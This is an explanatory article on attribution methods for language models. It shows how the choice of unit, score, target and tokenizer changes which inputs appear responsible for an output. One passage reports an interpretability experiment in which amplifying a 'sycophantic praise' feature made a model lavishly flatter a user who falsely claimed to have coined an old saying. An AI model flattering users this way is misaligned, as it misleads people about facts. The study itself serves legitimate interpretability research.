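# How the choice of explanatory unit shapes conclusions about a language model's reasoning

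## What an explanation of a language model attaches its scores to

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces an output, such as the next word of a sentence, a whole answer, or a label like "positive" or "negative". Training sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights, and people can learn almost nothing from reading them about why a particular input led to a particular output. A common way to explain an output is attribution, which scores how much each part of the input, or of the model's internal state, contributed to it. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists words, phrases and longer spans of text among the parts that can receive a score.

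The explanatory unit is the kind of thing that receives a score, and choosing it is separate from choosing the scoring method. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applies one method, erasing something and measuring the change in the output, to single numbers in a word's vector, units inside the network, words and phrases. In everyday work, the explanatory unit is often the software's default. The library presented in *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) scores whole words unless the user asks for something else, because its developers consider smaller pieces hard to interpret.

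### One sentence, five explanations

Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that rates how positive a text is, scores the review "clever and not terrible" by a simple invented rule. "Clever" adds 2 points, "and" adds nothing, "not" subtracts 1 and "terrible" subtracts 3. "Not" and "terrible" together also add a bonus of 5, because "not" cancels the insult. The output is 2 − 1 − 3 + 5 = 3, which is a positive rating.

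Here are five explanations of that 3. Each score is the fall in the output when the unit goes missing.

| Explanatory unit | Scores |
|---|---|
| Subword tokens | clever 2, and 0, not 4, terr 2, ible 2 |
| Words | clever 2, and 0, not 4, terrible 2 |
| Words, with one phrase kept whole | clever 2, and 0, not terrible 1 |
| Concept | praise 3 |
| Internal feature | negated criticism 5 |

For the first row, we assume that the classifier needs both pieces to recognise "terrible". In the concept row, rewriting the review to remove all praise lowers the output to 0. For the last row, we assume that a component inside the model detects criticism that the writer takes back, and that switching off this component removes the 5-point bonus.

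The scores in the table are all correct under the rule, but "not" ranks first when each word is scored separately, and "clever" ranks first when "not terrible" is scored as one unit. Someone who saw only the word scores might conclude that the classifier depends mainly on negation, and might be puzzled that "terrible" counts in the film's favour.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Splitting "terrible" into "terr" and "ible" illustrates what a tokenizer does, which is cut text into the subword tokens a model reads, though many tokenizers would keep such a common word whole. Tokenizers exist because a model's fixed vocabulary can't contain every word. Earlier translation systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and failed on words outside them. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem by adapting a compression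 algorithm called byte pair encoding.

The procedure first splits every word in a training text into single characters and adds a mark for the end of the word. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. The example code from Sennrich and colleagues uses a tiny text in which "newest" occurs six times, "low" five times, "widest" three times and "lower" twice. "e" is followed by "s" nine times, and no pair occurs more often, so the first merge produces "es" and the second produces "est". After ten merges, "newest" is a single symbol, while "widest", which is half as frequent, is still three: "wi", "d" and "est".

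This procedure does not use meaning. "Est" is the English superlative ending, but it became a symbol because it was frequent. Sennrich and colleagues noted that not all of their cuts produce pieces that a translator could work with separately. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes additions to Captum, an open-source explanation library. It gives a plainer example, in which a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". A score for "ending" in a sentence about money is hard to interpret. The cuts can also affect the score of the whole word if someone computes it by adding up the scores of the pieces.

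### Three ways to compute a score

The set $D$ contains all the units in the input, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the units in $S$ are present. A baseline takes the place of the absent units. It may be a gap, a filler token, a vector of zeros or a plausible substitute. In one example, Miglani and colleagues replace the city "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" so that the model still gets a normal sentence.

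The leave-one-out score removes one unit and keeps everything else:

$$\phi_i = f(D) - f(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Without "not", the classifier's output is 2 − 3 = −1, so "not" scores 3 − (−1) = 4.

The method needs one extra run of the model per unit, and its scores can be negative. When Li and colleagues applied it to film reviews, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the correct, very positive label more likely. Its weakness is that it tests each unit only with all the others present. The word scores in the table add up to 8, although the output is 3, because removing either word of "not terrible" removes the 5-point bonus, so the bonus is counted twice. Conversely, if either of two words is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, and both score zero.

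The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging. Start from an empty input, add the units one at a time, and note how much the output changes when unit $i$ arrives. Then average that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. In half of all orders, "terrible" comes before "not" and changes the output by −3. In the other half, it comes after "not" and changes the output by −3 + 5 = 2. Its Shapley value is therefore ½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −0.5.

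Calculated the same way, "not" gets 1.5, "clever" 2 and "and" 0, which add up to 3. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among explanations that give each unit one score and add the scores up, this is the only one with all three of these properties: the scores sum to the output, an absent unit gets zero, and a unit's score never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes more. The proof holds for a given way of dividing the input into units. Dividing it into words gives one set of scores and dividing it into phrases gives another, and the proof is not a reason to prefer words to phrases. Each extra unit also doubles the number of subsets, so in practice people sample some of the orders instead of computing the scores exactly.

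Gradient methods remove nothing. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one of those numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. If the output rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is zero, even though the input caused the whole rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore averaged the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. They called the result Integrated Gradients:

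$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Each word of the review can be represented by a variable that ranges from 0 to 1, with the bonus equal to 5 times the product of the variables for "not" and "terrible". When every variable equals $\alpha$, the gradient for "terrible" is −3 + 5α, which averages −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1.

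Sundararajan and colleagues proved that these scores always add up to the change in the output, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property they called completeness. The computation approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, so a user can check the total and add steps if it is off. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on the review, but they can differ. If a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the numbers go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

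On real text, the gradient method gives a score to every number in the list that represents each token, and software adds these up to get one score per token. Gradient scores therefore apply first to subword tokens, and getting scores for larger units takes another step. With leave-one-out or Shapley values, an analyst can choose to score words or sentences from the start.

The score also depends on the method. With the same classifier and the same unit, "terrible" scores 2 by leave-one-out and −0.5 by the other two methods, so a fair comparison of units has to hold the method fixed.

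### Units inside the model

Activations are the numbers that a model computes on the way from input to output. They differ from text to text, whereas the weights are fixed after training. The first activations are the embeddings, one list of numbers for each token. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the next stage, the residual stream, as a shared memory that each layer reads from and adds its own result to, without overwriting what is there. Partway through the network, the activations at the word "terrible" also carry information about the words before it, so the model can treat "not terrible" differently from "truly terrible".

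A neuron is one computing element within a layer, and its activation is a single number. This makes neurons the obvious internal unit to score, but they are often a poor choice because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A high score for that neuron would not show which of the four was involved. One suspected cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

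A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to undo this mixing. It has two layers. The encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the original:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the space of activations, called a learned feature; $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.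 The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description. Researchers labelled one feature "sycophantic praise" because it responded to lavish compliments. In an experiment also included in the reissued *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), they held this feature at five times its highest observed value while a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The altered model praised the user extravagantly, whereas the unaltered model had pointed out that the saying was old. An intervention like this shows that a feature can affect the output. To score a feature's part in an ordinary prediction, a researcher can set it to zero and measure the change, which is leave-one-out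 again. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

### Shortcuts and faithfulness

These scores can help catch shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are not the reason it is right. Sundararajan and colleagues found one by applying Integrated Gradients to a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. The method credited sensible phrases such as "how many" for numerical questions, but it also revealed that the model used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

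A finding like that is useful only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the model's output. An explanation can look plausible without being faithful. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones. Guided backpropagation, a popular method for highlighting the important parts of an input, still produced similar-looking pictures, so the pictures could not have depended much on what the networks had learned.

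The usual tests of faithfulness are deletion and insertion, the two that Poché and colleagues include in their library. The deletion test removes units from the input, highest score first, and records the output after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty or neutral input and adds the units in the same order, so faithful scores should make the output rise quickly. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests of this kind, since an output may collapse merely because the damaged input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

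The test results also depend on the choice of unit. In the review, "not" ranks first when each word is scored separately, and deleting it lowers the output from 3 to −1. When "not terrible" is scored as one unit, "clever" ranks first, and deleting it lowers the output only to 1. The word scores therefore do better at the first step of the deletion test. They do worse on insertion, because "not" alone brings the output to −1, while "clever" alone brings it to 2.

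Two analysts with these two rankings could disagree about what the classifier relies on while agreeing on the exact rule it follows. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) treats the eligible set, the units allowed to receive a score, as something the analyst has to choose and state along with the output being explained. If that is right, some disagreements between explanations are about the unit rather than the model. An invented classifier can show that such disagreements are possible, but it takes evidence from real models to show how often they arise and how much difference they make.

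## Stating the question before choosing the unit

The invented review classifier produced a single number, so there was no doubt about what its scores explained. A model that writes text has no single output of this kind. It produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of $T$ predictions:

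$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

The model computes the probability of each token from the prompt and all the tokens written before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) treats each step as a separate classification, in which the model picks one item from its vocabulary using an input one token longer than the last. A 200-token answer therefore contains 200 outputs, and all but the last are also inputs to later steps. Someone who asks why the model gave that answer might be asking about one word or the whole answer, and might be looking for the cause in the prompt or in the model's earlier words.

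### The five parts of an Attribution Contract

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, by Giang Nguyen, lists five things that an analyst should state alongside any set of scores:

- The score is the number that the explanation divides among the units. It could be a token's probability, or its logit, which is the raw number that the model converts into a probability.
- The conditioning is whatever the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token stays in the input at its real value, but the method never removes or varies it, so it can't receive any credit.
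- The target is the piece of output to explain, such as one token, a sentence or the whole answer.
- The generation process is the way the model produces text. Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model fills in an unfinished text over many passes, in no set order, so an analyst could also ask which pass settled on "Paris" as the capital of France.
- The eligible set contains the units that may receive credit.

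The explanatory unit is part of the last item. An analyst can change the eligible set from "the tokens of the prompt" to "the sentences of the prompt" without changing the other four items.

Nguyen's main example is a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and answers "Le chien est noir." If the target is "noir" and every earlier token is eligible for credit, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If the analyst holds "Le chien est" fixed and makes only the prompt eligible, the credit moves to "black". If the target is the whole French sentence and only the prompt is eligible, the score adds up the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, so "dog" can receive credit for "chien" and "black" for "noir".

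The model, the text, the method and the unit are the same in all three settings, and the three maps still differ.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Confusing these settings can lead to the wrong fix. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in the document. An analyst scores every token before the false word, in both the document and the unfinished summary. Most of the score goes to the last few words of the summary, and little goes to the document. The analyst concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model made the fact up from its own earlier words.

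When a model makes an error while summarizing a document, attribution scores may give credit to the summary tokens it has already written. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating that credit as an answer to a question about the prompt. The scores are correct, but they show what helped to predict the next token. To find out whether the document misled the model, the analyst has to hold the summary fixed up to the error and score only the document. An explanation based on the model's own tokens could justify changing how it generates text, while one based on the document could lead to a confusing passage that someone can rewrite.

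Holding the summary fixed can also mislead, because the document may have acted through an earlier word of the summary. Walker and Ewetz try to trace this kind of indirect influence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general form of this error, in which a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another.

### How much the eligible set matters

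Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, using 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token, with vectors of zeros as the baseline and all earlier tokens eligible. These are the average shares of the credit, ignoring plus and minus signs:

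| Part of the input | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| The model's own generated tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

The system prompt is a standing instruction to the model, and chat-template tokens are the markers that software puts around each message. In the map, the model's own words received slightly more credit than the question it was answering, so a reader who took the map as an explanation in terms of the prompt would be misled.

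Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed, so that only prompt tokens could be credited, and compared the two rankings of those tokens. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The overlap between their top fives was 0.56, so on average about two of the five tokens differed.

An invented formula shows how holding part of the prompt fixed can change the ranking of the prompt tokens. Let the logit of "noir" be $4bp + 3t$, where $b$, $p$ and $t$ are 1 when "black", "Le chien est" and "French" are present, and 0 when they are absent. When all three can receive attribution, Integrated Gradients splits the 4 points evenly between "black" and "Le chien est", so each gets 2, while "French" gets 3. When "Le chien est" is held fixed, "black" gets all 4 points and ranks above "French".

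This matters in practice because many existing tools score all the tokens and then set the scores of the generated ones to zero, as Walker and Ewetz point out. In the formula, "French" would then still have the highest score. So setting a token's score to zero is different from holding the token fixed, at least for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Leave-one-out gives "black" 4 points either way, because it always tests a unit with everything else present.

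### Credit that goes to template and start tokens

Much of the 36% for template tokens went to the token that marks the start of the text. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and they often direct much of it to this start token. One explanation, from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), is that this makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the other tokens. The start token carries little information about the text. *BOS Summary* (2026) found that, in two models that process both images and text, the internal representation of the start token was nearly the same whatever the input.

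The start token's share also depends on the method. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compared two rules for passing credit back through GPT-2, an older open model, on short prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". When credit followed attention, the start token received 28.9% of the positive credit and ranked first on 32% of the prompts. When credit followed what each token contributed to a layer's output, the start token received 18.8% and never ranked first.

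Integrated Gradients has a related problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's path distorts scores near a baseline of zeros, partly because of attention to the start token. A different method could therefore give a share far from the 36% that Nguyen measured.

Researchers often exclude these tokens. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ignores credit that goes to the start token, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out punctuation and formatting markers. The software in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lets users exclude template text such as "Context:", and even the question. Excluding tokens makes a map easier to read, but if a stray comma did change the answer, an explanation that leaves out commas could not show it.

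### Changing only the score

An analyst who has settled on one target token still has to choose which number to explain. Nguyen compared the token's logit, its probability and the logarithm of its probability, and kept everything else the same:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

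The last row is the most surprising, because a token's log-probability rises whenever its probability does. The reason lies in the gradients. Writing $z_t$ for the target's logit, $p_t$ for its probability, and $v$ for each item in the vocabulary:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t$$

The first equation means that a prompt word that raises every logit equally gets credit when the score is the logit, but none when it is the log-probability. In the second, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p_t$, so they rank the inputs identically at any single point. But Integrated Gradients averages over a path along which $p_t$ changes, so explaining the probability gives more weight to the points where $p_t$ is higher. Leave-one-out has no path, so for a single target token it ranks the inputs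 the same way whether the score is the probability or the log-probability.

A raw logit can also mislead because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any of the probabilities. GPT-2's logits are often around −100. When Chen and colleagues used a method whose scores add up to the raw logit, the total was negative on 99.5% of their examples, and the map came out inverted. They avoided this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary.

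Other scores change the question more explicitly. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) explained why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which mainly shows that a verb ending in "-ing" should follow. Yin and Neubig instead explained the difference between the scores of two possible next words. "Dog" then accounted for "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" accounted for "barking" rather than "walking".

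Sometimes no single token is the right thing to explain. Liu and colleagues had a model continue a series of numbers, and it spread its prediction over about 20 candidates. Explaining the correct one, "84", identified only the inputs that favoured 84. Explaining the model's confidence gave a more useful account of what the forecast relied on.

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues handle this by changing the input, generating a new answer and measuring how similar it is to the original answer. The rankings they got this way clearly differed from those they got from log-probabilities. They recommend log-probabilities where available. But the 88 machine-learning practitioners in their user study, which measured how convincing the explanations looked, tended to find one of the similarity measures more faithful.

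The choice of score also affects which units inside the model appear important. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found that, in Llama-7B, explanations of the probability favoured neurons in the deepest layers, while explanations of the log-probability favoured neurons in somewhat earlier layers.

### Comparing explanations that use different units

Nguyen's rankings come from one method, one model and short answers, and generated tokens could get quite a different share of the credit in an answer of several pages. Integrated Gradients also works poorly on OLMoE. The model sends each token to only a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. As the method moves from the baseline to the real input, the choice of experts can switch abruptly, and gradients miss the resulting jumps. In a test on 60 questions, the scores left a median of 56% of the change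 in the logit unexplained with 20 steps and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the unexplained share at 200 steps to 17%.

Some of the reordering could therefore be numerical error. The rankings were still informative, since they beat random orderings on 91% of targets in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The evidence shows that these choices can change an explanation, but the exact correlations may not carry over to other models.

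Nguyen ranked only tokens throughout the experiment, which is why the results matter for comparing units. Suppose one team scores tokens by their effect on the logit of a single word, and another scores sentences by their effect on the log-probability of the whole answer. If the teams disagree, nobody can tell whether the unit is responsible, because the score and the target also differ. A fair comparison changes the unit and keeps the method, score, target, conditioning and generation process the same. Both explanations should also cover the same text, so that if one includes the model's own words, the other does too.

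The same applies to testing an explanation. If the target is an existing answer, the analyst should change the prompt and recompute the probability of that answer. Letting the model write a new answer changes the target, and the new answer can differ greatly from the original. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) suppressed one word in each of a set of maths problems and found that a small open model changed its reasoning substantially in 29.4% of cases and its final answer in 23.0%.

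Once the question is clear, it usually narrows down the sensible units:

- Why did the model give this particular answer? Sentences or passages of the source text are a good start, because a person can read them and correct them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score parts of the supplied text by their effect on the probability of the whole response. An analyst can then divide the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words.
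- Is the model biased? Concepts suit this question, because a name, a pronoun or a school can all reveal the same fact about a person, and word scores would divide the effect among them. Token scores can still provide a lead. Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model's prediction of "liberal" depended on the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" on "the South".
- What procedure does the model follow? This calls for units inside the model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". "Texas" is not in the prompt, so no score for a piece of the prompt can reveal that step. Arora and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping neurons that play similar roles.

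## Scoring subword tokens, and what the tokenizer does to the scores

Many attribution tools score subword tokens first, even when the analyst's question is about sentences or concepts. This makes sense because tokens are what the model reads, and a gradient method scores each one without any further decision by the analyst. Larger units need a rule from outside the model for where one unit ends and the next begins. In English, spaces can mark the boundaries between words, but Chinese is written without spaces between words, so two programs can divide the same text into different words.

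Token scores can also reveal problems that larger units hide. Tokenizers often split long numbers at arbitrary places, and *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) cites experiments in which grouping the digits differently changed how well models did arithmetic. If a model makes a mistake because the tokenizer splits 1234 into "123" and "4", a single score for the whole number doesn't show the cause.

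But the tokenizer's cuts can also distort the scores.

### Words cut into pieces

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) gives an example from Spanish. Spanish BERT, trained only on Spanish, represents "desagradable" ("unpleasant") as one token, while Multilingual BERT, trained on 104 languages, splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble".

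Suppose that both models rate reviews by the same invented rule. "Desagradable" lowers the rating by 3 points, and "caro" ("expensive"), a single token in both models, lowers it by 2. Multilingual BERT needs all three pieces to recognise the longer word. In Spanish BERT, "desagradable" scores −3 and ranks first as the strongest influence, whichever method the analyst uses. In multilingual BERT, the result depends on the method:

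- With Shapley values, the 3-point drop comes when the last of the three pieces arrives. Each piece is last in a third of the orders, so each scores −1, and "caro" now ranks first with −2.
- With leave-one-out, removing any one piece destroys the word, so each piece scores the full −3. One word takes the top three places.

So splitting can make a word look less important or more important than it is, although the two models follow the same rule.

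Removing a piece also leaves the rest of the word behind. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits "defectos" ("defects") into "def", "ecto" and "s". Without "def", the model receives "ectos", which is not a Spanish word and may never have appeared in training, so the change in the output may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. In other cases the remainder is a real word with a different meaning. One tokenizer in Ayoobi and colleagues' experiments splits "repaid" into "re" and "paid". Deleting "re" from "The loan was repaid" gives "The loan was paid", so the score for "re" measures the effect of replacing one verb with another, not what "repaid" contributed.

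### Unequal splitting across languages

Zhao and Aletras use two measures of how much a tokenizer splits text. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word, and the splitting ratio is the share of words split into more than one token. On their English data, the tokenizer of XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages, had a fertility of 1.319 and split 26.1% of words. The tokenizer of RoBERTa, a similar model trained only on English, had a fertility of 1.125 and split 7.6%. Zhao and Aletras left Chinese out of this analysis because both measures depend on knowing where words end.

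The token premium is another measure, and it does not depend on word boundaries because it compares translations of the same text. It is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number it takes in a reference language, usually English. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) measured it for 31 languages and seven tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The premium for Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, reached 10 in older tokenizers and was still 6.8 in the newest commercial one. Indigenous languages of South America had premiums between 1.6 and 2.7.

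At a premium of 6.8, an English sentence of 10 tokens becomes an Amharic sentence of 68. A method whose scores add up to the output then divides the same total among 68 tokens instead of 10, so the average score falls to about a seventh. A tool that highlights every token above a fixed score could highlight several English words and nothing in the Amharic translation. Exact Shapley values also need 1,024 subsets for 10 tokens and about 300 billion billion for 68, so an analyst with a fixed amount of compute gets rougher estimates for Amharic.

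Giving each language its own tokenizer would not remove the inequality. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports on about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers for 97 languages. Premiums still varied widely across languages when the amount of training data, its content and the vocabulary size were the same.

### One text, several token sequences

Scores apply to a particular sequence of tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Many vocabularies contain "February" twice, once with a space in front and once without. A model can also build a word from smaller tokens even when the word has its own token. For example, "unbelievable" may be one token or the three tokens "un", "bel" and "ievable".

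Ayoobi and colleagues tested how models handle these variants. They took news articles, bracketed 5% of the words, excluding very common ones such as "the", and told each model to replace the bracketed words and leave everything else alone. They ran more than 11,000 such replacements on open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Sometimes the model wrote a new word, sometimes it repeated the old one with the same tokens, and sometimes it produced different tokens that spelled the same word, which the researchers called a "phantom edit".

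They examined the phantom edits of one model, Gemma3-4B, more closely. In 72.2% of them, the model had exchanged a single token for another, typically the version with a space for the version without. In 19.7% it used more tokens than the original, and in only 2.3% it used fewer. When the researchers blocked the tokens responsible, phantom edits fell to 0–5% of replacements in every model, and the models wrote new words more often.

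Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models treat different token sequences as different words, and so treat the replacement as done. Copying could also explain some cases. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that repeats the word without the bracket may switch to the version with a space. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

On either reading, the visible text does not show which tokens the model processed. An attribution map prints both versions of "February" identically, although the model represents them with different vectors and their scores may differ. When an analyst removes a token, some software deletes it directly from the model's input, while other software deletes it from the text and runs the tokenizer again. The second run may split the neighbouring letters differently, so removing one unit can change others. An analyst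 can avoid confusion by saving the exact token sequence with the scores.

Ayoobi and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that gives a model the same text split into tokens in two different ways. They propose it for studying reasoning and arithmetic, but it would also suit attribution. If the model's answer stays the same but the ranking of the words changes, the ranking depends on how the text is tokenized.

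### When the model's own word is split

The word an analyst wants to explain can also consist of several tokens. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, scored how much each of the ten preceding words contributed to a model's prediction of the next word in a story. They then used the scores to predict brain activity in people who had listened to the same story. When the next word had several tokens, they explained only the first. In two of their three models, the first token was sometimes only a space, in which case they explained the second.

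As with a whole answer, the log-probability of a split word is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(\text{repaid}) = \log p(\text{re}) + \log p(\text{paid} \mid \text{re})$$

Explaining only the first piece of a word can miss what affects the rest of it. Suppose a model continues "The loan was finally" with "repaid", giving "re" a probability of 0.4 and then "paid" a probability of 0.5, so the whole word has a probability of 0.2. If the analyst removes "loan", the model might still give "re" a probability of 0.4, because "released" and "repaired" are now good candidates, but give "paid" only 0.05. The probability of "repaid" falls from 0.2 to 0.02, yet "loan" scores zero if the analyst explains only "re".

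These numbers are invented, and the harm varies from word to word. After "Jub", the word is almost certain to be "Jubilee", so explaining only the first piece loses little. A common prefix such as "re" could begin many words, so explaining it alone loses more. Occasional errors may matter little for Rahimi and colleagues, who combined scores from several thousand words. Someone explaining a single answer should use the whole sum, and should hold "re" fixed while explaining "paid".

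### Preferences built into the methods

Some attribution methods favour certain positions or kinds of token whatever the text contains. One example is the start token that absorbs much of the attribution. To find others, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, gave random labels to random sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas, so that no token was informative. They trained two classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, with ten random seeds each, and the classifiers did no better than chance. They then used six attribution methods to pick the most important token in each of 1,000 test sequences.

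If there is no real cue to find, each of the 20 positions should rank first about 5% of the time. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the results departed from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. Vanilla Gradient, which uses the gradient at the input itself, usually had the strongest position bias. It scored between 0.24 and 0.66 in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, and in one of them it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated Gradients never scored above 0.23. Explanations of ModernBERT, the newer classifier, tended to favour particular positions less than BERT's did, but particular words or punctuation marks more.

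At least some of the bias came from the methods, because the six methods gave different explanations of the same trained classifiers. Some may also have come from the classifiers, since a classifier trained on random labels might still react to something irrelevant, such as the first token, and an explanation that showed this would be correct. The methods that differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased, so an analyst who runs several methods has some reason to distrust an outlier.

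Two common faithfulness tests did not detect the problem. Sufficiency keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while comprehensiveness removes those tokens and checks whether it changes. Both gave results near zero for every method, because removing a token hardly changes predictions that don't depend on any particular token.

Similar patterns appear on real text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied a gradient method to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, as it classified film reviews. For a review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the method ranked "a" first and ignored the adjectives. Rahimi and colleagues found that words at both ends of the ten-word window received much more of the score than words in the middle.

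Some of that skew may be real, since the most recent words often matter most for predicting the next one. To separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position, Rahimi and colleagues slid the window along the story one word at a time, so that each word received a score at every distance from the prediction. Kamp and colleagues did something similar with real sentences about causes and effects, presenting each group of three in all six orders so that no position should have had an advantage overall. BERT's explanations were still slightly biased towards the last sentence.

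### Does heavier splitting make explanations less faithful?

If splitting distorts scores, explanations should be worse where the tokenizer splits more. Zhao and Aletras found evidence for this by comparing multilingual models with models trained on one language. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness across five languages, 15 classification tasks and five attribution methods. They divided each result by the result for randomly assigned scores, so 1 means no better than random.

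Explanations of XLM-R were less faithful than explanations of the corresponding single-language models. In French, comprehensiveness was 1.055 for XLM-R and 1.510 for French RoBERTa. For English, Spanish and French, Zhao and Aletras compared the gap in faithfulness between the models with the gap in how much their tokenizers split words, and found correlations between −0.79 and −0.91. Where the multilingual tokenizer split words much more than its counterpart, the multilingual model's explanations tended to be less faithful.

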